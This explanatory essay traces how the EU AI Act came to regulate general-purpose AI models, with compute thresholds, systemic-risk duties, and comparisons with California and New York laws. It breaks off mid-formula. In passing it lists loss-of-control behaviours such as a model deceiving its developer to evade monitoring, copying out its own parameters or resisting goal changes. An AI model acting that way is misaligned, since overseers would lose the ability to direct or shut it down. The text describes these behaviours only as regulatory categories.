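# Could general-purpose AI models lead to artificial general intelligence, and should the law depend on the answer?

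## AI without a fixed purpose, and a law that assumed one

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It regulates AI much as older EU laws regulate lifts, toys and medical devices. A company must meet safety requirements before it can sell a product in the EU, and the requirements are stricter for more dangerous uses.

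That scheme was hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the ones inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products, so there is no single use by which to judge it. The EU's institutions added rules for these models during the negotiations, and people have defended those rules for different reasons. Some want the models covered because they may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Others deny that the models are a path to AGI, and still others think the law doesn't need to settle the question. People have confused the similar-sounding terms "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" since the first EU draft to mention general-purpose systems.

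### Risk by intended purpose

Under EU product safety law, the requirements for a product depend on the use its manufacturer intends. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, the permeable synthetic fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer has to follow the standard EN 15382:2018 if it sells a geotextile for roads, and EN 13361:2018 if it sells the same fabric for dams.

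Purpose can also determine whether a product works at all. The EU regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. Consumer law is similar. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony that stood two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit.

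The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) applied this method to AI. As Boine and Rolnick explain, the Commission defined "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. (The provider is the company that develops a system and places it on the market under its own name.) This purpose is shown by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An annex listed high-risk uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. If the stated purpose was on the list, strict duties applied, and their content depended on that purpose. Tests had to suit the purpose but did not need to go beyond it. The required level of accuracy and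 the time a company had to keep its logs also depended on the purpose.

A program that estimates from photographs whether moles are skin cancers has a specific purpose, which is to help dermatologists decide which moles to biopsy. It is a medical device, and the Commission's proposal counted AI as high-risk if it came in a product that already needed an outside safety check, as diagnostic devices of this kind do. Because the program's purpose is known, a regulator can find out how many melanomas it misses, whether it does as well on dark skin as on light, and whether the patients in the training photographs resemble those in the clinics where doctors will use it.

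A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate, summarise and answer questions. One person might use it to draft birthday greetings, another to rank job applicants, and a third to ask whether a mole looks dangerous. The Commission's list included ranking job applicants but not drafting birthday greetings, yet the same model does both, and its developer may have had neither use in mind. Nobody can tell what error rate a regulator should accept until somebody picks a use.

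The Commission's proposal left out general-purpose models even though they already existed. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick attribute the omission partly to path dependence, because the Commission had decided in a White Paper of February 2020 to judge AI by sector and intended use, and it kept to that plan. They also blame the scandals of the preceding years. One of the best known concerned COMPAS, software that scored American defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was mostly a statistical regression on five or six variables. Officials thinking of such software will tend to picture AI as a tool for one kind of decision about one person, with faults that come from its data. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act with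 some autonomy to achieve goals, but by 2021 its definition began with the word "software". It is hard to prove what officials had in mind, but this explanation fits the White Paper, where bias in predicting reoffending was one of very few concrete harms mentioned.

### Tasks first, or training first

The simplest way to distinguish fixed-purpose from general-purpose systems is by when people choose their tasks. Developers train a fixed-purpose system to do tasks they have already chosen, whereas people choose tasks for a general-purpose system after its initial training, perhaps with some further training. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in a text, and developers later used it for translation and writing code. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, defines a general-purpose system as one that can do,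 or adapt to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which nobody specifically trained it. Boine and Rolnick use almost the same wording.

A system can have many functions and still fail this test. A voice assistant may set alarms, play music and recognise its owner, but if engineers trained a separate model for each function, the assistant is a bundle of fixed-purpose systems and can perform only the functions they built into it.

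*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces the technology's development from traditional machine learning to foundation models. Traditional machine learning, from the mid-2000s or earlier, needed a new set of labelled examples and a new model for every task. These models could be brittle, and one that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s developers began to train a model on a large dataset for one task and then adapt it to others, a practice called transfer learning. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data at very large scale, appeared around 2020. One such model can serve many applications, and much of what it does emerges from the data without anyone designing it.

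*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* distinguishes four dimensions along which an AI system can be general: ability, domain, task and output. An ability is a broad kind of activity, such as language or vision. A domain is a sector of the economy, such as health care or education. A task is a specified problem or goal, such as summarising a report; "processing text" is too vague to count. An output is an individual result, such as an essay, an image or a particular series of moves in a game.

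A system can be general in one of these respects and narrow in another. An image classifier has one ability and one task, but it is general by domain because hospitals, farms and car factories may all use it. Driving a car is a single task that requires many abilities. The article defines generality by tasks, partly because machine-learning researchers already work with them and can measure performance on them. The early EU drafts instead used the phrase "generally applicable functions" and gave image and speech recognition as examples. Under that wording, an ordinary speech recogniser is a general-purpose system even though its purpose is fixed.

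None of the four dimensions measures how well a system performs. Capability is how well a system does a given task, while generality is how widely and evenly its competence spreads across different tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, was extremely capable but could do nothing else. A system could also attempt every kind of task and be mediocre at all of them. A rule that selects AI systems by their breadth will therefore cover some mediocre systems and exclude AlphaGo.

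### What people mean by AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2026 paper, came up with the phrase independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

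Definitions have multiplied since. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine, which differ widely. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" must have a mind, which nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, and one of his proposed tests, working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen, would require a body. Mustafa Suleyman's test for what he calls artificial capable intelligence is whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's best language models were already AGI, since they could discuss and attempt such a variety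 of things. At the opposite extreme, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires an AI to do every cognitive task better than the smartest humans.

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose classifying AI systems on a grid instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. One axis is performance, which corresponds to capability, and the other is generality. They leave out physical skills and rate a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The examples in the table are theirs, mostly from 2023.

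| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | not yet achieved |
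| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

To be rated at a level in the general column, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so for English prose the comparison is with adults fluent in English. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at level 1 in 2023 because, although it was already "competent" at short essays and simple code, its mathematics and factual accuracy were poor. That rating is three years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

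The grid is more useful for locating disagreements. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at level 1, Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) at level 2, and OpenAI's at level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using definitions three levels apart without knowing it.

The framework by Morris and colleagues is unfinished, as they admit. It does not settle which tasks count or what share of them a system has to pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a graded scale of generality. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues classify systems only as narrow or general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a problem that would matter more to a legislator,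 which is that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and the laboratory that drew up the framework still controls both. A law that adopted the framework would therefore rely on a standard controlled by one of the companies it has to assess.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure AGI numerically. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory in the psychology of intelligence, gives each a weight of 10 per cent, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, the OpenAI model of August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The weights are equal in order to reward breadth, and different weights would change the totals.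 Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, though a different ten. They would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, but they think existing benchmarks cannot yet support the comparison.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered GPT-4 to be AGI, Morris and colleagues classed it as an "emerging" system, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it barely a quarter of the marks. Little of this difference comes from disagreement about what GPT-4 could do.

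The term "general-purpose" requires much less than any of these. A model must be able to do a range of tasks, but it doesn't have to be compared with a median adult, a skilled adult or the cleverest person alive. An AGI would certainly count as general-purpose, but GPT-3 did too, and hardly anyone took it for AGI.

### From an exemption to a category of its own

The Commission's proposal had to pass through the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warned of the gap during the public consultation of August 2021, as did others. Uuk works for the institute and so has a stake in this account, but the Council's own papers show that governments were discussing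 the problem before the end of 2021.

Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) on 29 November. Under a recital reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), general-purpose systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the regulation, so marketing one should trigger none of its requirements.

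Under Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring anyone under the law. A company counted as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it marketed or used such a system under its own name for a regulated purpose or built it into a product with such a purpose. The same rules applied to open-source systems. If a firm had used GPT-3 to build and sell a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm, not OpenAI, would have been responsible for it.

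People who worried about AGI noticed the text quickly. In one online discussion, a participant welcomed it as the first time an important government had considered regulating "general AI". Another replied that, given the definition, it would do no more to make AGI safe than the rules for narrow systems did, and someone else observed that the drafters seemed to mean GPT-3. The sceptics were plainly right about the definition, which gave examples such as translation and speech recognition and did not mention human-level ability. The article that had caused the excitement was an exemption. Still, the hope had some basis, because once a law has a category for systems without a purpose, later drafters can attach duties to it. Some in the discussion were already suggesting duties, such as requiring developers to check whether customers were putting their systems to high-risk uses. Another participant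 preferred having no rule for the moment to having one that fitted badly.

Within six months, a new draft proposed duties for general-purpose systems. France held the presidency in the first half of 2022, and the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with three new articles. A general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would itself have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and accuracy, but not human oversight. Because these systems had no fixed purpose, references to intended purpose in the high-risk requirements would be read as references to possible use as a high-risk system.

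This substitution is drastic for a language model, which could be put to almost every use on the high-risk list. But the French text also included an exemption that was nearly as broad. A provider escaped the new duties if it excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions, did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Micro, small and medium-sized firms were exempt in any case. The definition also still depended on intention, because it covered systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", so a system whose developer had nothing particular in mind would have been hard to classify.

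On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states unanimously adopted their common position, which placed certain obligations on providers of general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) records the adoption date.

The Slovenian text is a year older than ChatGPT and the French text half a year older, and the governments' common position came six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon to have been a response to it. These dates conflict with a common account of the AI Act, in which ChatGPT took the legislators by surprise. In Boine and Rolnick's version, policymakers realised after the release that the Act had a significant gap and decided, late in the process, to add provisions. Uuk is closer to the record when he writes that ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore.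 Gstrein and colleagues report that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised the legislators. That can be true even if the problem was already known, since the officials who drafted the Council's texts were a small part of those who had to vote.

Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 reflected that attention. A later note from the Council of the EU compares the Council's Article 4b, on general-purpose AI systems, with Parliament's new Article 28b, which set requirements for foundation models. Parliament now wanted to regulate the model itself, before it was built into any product. This was among the most disputed subjects when the institutions negotiated that autumn. Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's position, which placed more emphasis on fundamental rights.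 France had itself written the first duties for general-purpose systems eighteen months earlier, while it held the Council presidency. The institutions reached a political deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

The final text dropped foundation models as a separate category. The Act covers general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems, which are usable products built on those models. All providers of such models have some duties, and those whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk have more. A model counts as general-purpose if it has "significant generality" and can do many different tasks competently, however its provider brings it to market. This definition depends on what the model can do rather than on the provider's intention, which was the test in the French definition. Generality and competence are also the two axes of Morris and colleagues' grid,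 but the Act's definition sets no human standard for either.

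## What AI law now requires of general-purpose models

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by more than its generality and competence. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the whole definition. Other companies must be able to integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition also mentions self-supervised training at scale, in which a model learns from a large amount of raw data without people labelling the examples, for instance by predicting the next word. Such training is typical but not required, so a developer that produced a general model another way would still come under the Act. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

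A model also needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes what the Act calls an AI system. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The legislators' stated reason for keeping the two apart, in *Recital 97*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, was legal certainty. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. They guide interpretation but impose no duties.)

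This separation lets the Act apply two sets of duties at once. A model's provider has duties however the model is used, while the high-risk duties still depend on intended purpose. Only an AI system can have an intended purpose under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text.

The Act also keeps the Slovenian presidency's idea. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system, but the developer of the underlying model now has duties too.

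### Duties of every provider

Those duties are in Article 53 and have applied since 2 August 2025. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, a provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model and the evaluation results. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy consumption. The list also includes the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, so intended purpose is still part of the rules for models, but only as an item to document.

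The provider must also give downstream companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. The law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) adds that providers must cooperate with the authorities, and that those based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documentation unless the model carries systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

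These rules make providers pass information down the supply chain to whoever eventually chooses a use for the model. They don't require the model to pass a test, as a mole-checking program must. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, most compliance teams mistakenly treat the Act as a problem for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although their own companies need the providers' documentation to meet requirements for the systems they build.

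### The figure for general-purpose models: 10^23

A company can't easily tell whether its model has "significant generality", because the phrase doesn't specify a quantity. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the definition drew heavy criticism when the final text of the Act came out. The European Commission responded with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began.

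The guidelines use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the working paper with the final version.

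The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the figure is only an indication. A model may exceed it without having significant generality, or fall below it and still be general and competent enough to qualify. The guidelines give as one example a model that only transcribes speech. It produces language and may have taken 10^24 FLOP to train, but it is not a general-purpose model because it performs one narrow task, though the early drafts would have covered it.

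### The figure for systemic risk: 10^25

The Act sets stricter rules for models with systemic risk. Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that use the models.

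High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other, whereas most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. If progress had stopped in 2023, the best models of that year would still have had high-impact capabilities, however far they were from matching a skilled adult. Conversely, a model could outperform most people at most tasks and still not meet the definition if its competitors were far ahead. The legislators chose a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve, and nobody has to decide what counts as human-level performance to apply it.

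The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online version of the provision, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class. The first is for technical tools and methods, including benchmarks, to show that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

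The Commission designates models using the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the model's inputs and outputs, its reach among business users (which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU) and its number of registered end users. Only one of the seven criteria comes close to what people mean by AGI. It covers how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. A mediocre model could meet the criterion on business users if it sold well.

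A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks despite meeting the condition.

The Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026 still contained the 10^25 figure. The Commission can, and when necessary must, amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. It would do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

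### Working out a model's training compute

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces developers cut text into, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

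Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model, but below the threshold for systemic risk. The same model would reach that threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The table adds two real models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Position under the two figures |
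|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | above 10^23 |
| Example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | above 10^23 |
| Same example, more text | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | above 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above 10^25 |

GPT-3, which the Commission's proposal of 2021 left out, would now count as a general-purpose model by a factor of three.

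For models with a "mixture of experts" design, the formula includes only the parameters used to process a given token. The legal figure is also cumulative. Under recital 111, it includes computation used to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as through fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore cross the threshold without any more initial training if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it afterwards.

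Compute also determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on five trillion more tokens. A company that adapted the model to its own archive of 100 million tokens would use about one fifty-thousandth of that compute. Few downstream companies are likely to become providers, so the duties for models will mostly stay with the few firms that train large models from scratch.

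If the modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that means a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Added duties for models with systemic risk

With Article 55, the Act begins to regulate the model's behaviour as well as its paperwork. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harmful things. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and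 its physical infrastructure.

The article requires providers to assess and mitigate risks, but it does not list those risks or set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Much therefore depends on the recitals and on the voluntary Code of Practice, which fills in the details.

### Fines, and the amendments of 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after these rules took effect, the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaking them. RiskTemplate gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Under Article 101 the higher of the two applies, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were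 on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept the definition of a general-purpose model, the classification rules, Annex XIII, the providers' duties and the fines in Article 101 unchanged. It postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

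In December 2026, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in force, though the Commission had not planned any. Most of the purpose-based scheme at the centre of its proposal is not yet in force. The developer of a new language model already has duties under the Act, while the developer of the mole-checking program has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk requirements, although it has to follow medical device law in the meantime.

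The European Union's amendments also changed who supervises products built on these models. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT. If an independent firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office's sole supervision has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

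A new prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell a system that lacks adequate safeguards if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification. Intended purpose alone would have been a poor test, because a general-purpose image generator can make these pictures even though its provider never meant it to. The second test depends instead on what the system can do and how well the provider has controlled it, so legislators can regulate one misuse of a general system without first giving the system a purpose.

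The law still relies on intended purpose in some places, though. The same amendments narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the categories that can make AI in a product high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, although a component whose failure would endanger people also counts as a safety component.

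### Concerns about AGI without the name

Neither "artificial general intelligence" nor "AGI" appears in the AI Act, even after the 2026 amendments. The closest term they added is "Agentic AI", which a new annex of codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems gives as an example of an emerging technology. No provider's duties depend on whether its model is AGI or is expected to become AGI.

The text still mentions some of the dangers that people associate with AGI. Recital 110, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, starts with more familiar harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. It then turns to risks identified in international discussions, including deliberate misuse, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and "unintended issues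 of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means whether a model pursues what people want it to pursue. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

A model could cause any of these problems without being an AGI. To copy itself to another computer, for example, it would need some skill with computers and access to the right files, and it could have both while being bad at law or cooking. The recital links systemic risk to a model's capabilities and reach rather than to AGI, and lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors that affect that risk.

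A recital can't create a duty, but this one affects how people read Article 55. A provider that has to assess "possible systemic risks" would find it hard to argue that these exclude loss of control, because the legislators listed issues of control in the recital.

The Code of Practice is much more specific. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

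The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. An appendix lists capabilities that providers should consider as sources of risk, including long-term planning, learning new tasks, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The same capabilities might well appear on a list of warning signs for AGI.

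The procedure does not depend on that interpretation. A signatory writes a safety framework that describes levels of risk and what it will do when a model reaches them. It evaluates the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it isn't. It gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the kind of harm. It is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. A regulator does not need a view on how close a model is to human intelligence to ask whether the company can still shut it down.

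The Code's weaknesses are that companies set their own levels of acceptable risk and don't have to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that doesn't sign still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show by other means that it meets them.

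Signing a code of practice does not guarantee that a company has complied either. The European Union's 2026 amendments describe these codes as having limited legal effect and creating no legal presumption that a signatory complies. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code for general-purpose models through an implementing act, a formal decision that would have made the code generally valid across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and if the code is adequate, providers may rely on it to show compliance.

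### State laws in the United States

California and New York have passed laws that resemble the EU's upper tier but cover fewer companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On the formula above, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. As in the EU, generality is part of the definition, since a foundation model must be designed for generality of output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

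SB 53 does not mention AGI, but its operative provisions explicitly cover loss of control. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage.

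New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in 2026. The act now uses the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and neither law's test includes AGI. The definitions are also largely the same, so loss of control counts as an incident in New York too. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

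| Law | Compute line | Further condition for the main duties | Where loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | 10^25 | none, and the Commission can designate models below the line | recital 110 and the voluntary Code of Practice |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | definitions of reportable incidents and catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | definitions close to California's |

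The EU's classification of models has no revenue condition. A small laboratory that trained an exceptionally capable model on borrowed computers would have the full systemic-risk duties in Europe, but in California only the lighter ones that apply to every frontier developer, such as reporting incidents. The states also have less room to adjust their figures. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

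## The case that general-purpose models lead towards AGI and must be covered

The EU's rules for general-purpose models never mention AGI, but some of the people who campaigned for them were worried about it. They made the technical claim that today's models are on a path to AGI, and the legal claim that lawmakers should cover the models before anyone can know how far that path goes. It is possible to accept either claim and reject the other.

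### How a text predictor might become an AGI

The technical argument starts from skills that nobody trained for. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word. Once it grew beyond a certain size, it could also do calculations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) points out. A plausible explanation is that the web contains a lot of sums, and a program can better predict what follows "348 + 271 =" if it can add. The same goes for translation and computer code, so predicting text very well takes many skills.

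*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists abilities that appeared rather suddenly as language models grew, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, since a test that gives no marks for a nearly correct answer can make steady progress look like a leap. But the argument for a route to AGI relies only on broad training producing skills that the designers didn't choose, whether suddenly or gradually, and few people dispute that this happens.

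The second step is that more computing power and more data improve these models by a predictable amount. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, review the evidence for this on behalf of Google DeepMind. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size increase, over six orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and others revised the curve in 2022. Their version of the "scaling law" is:

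L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

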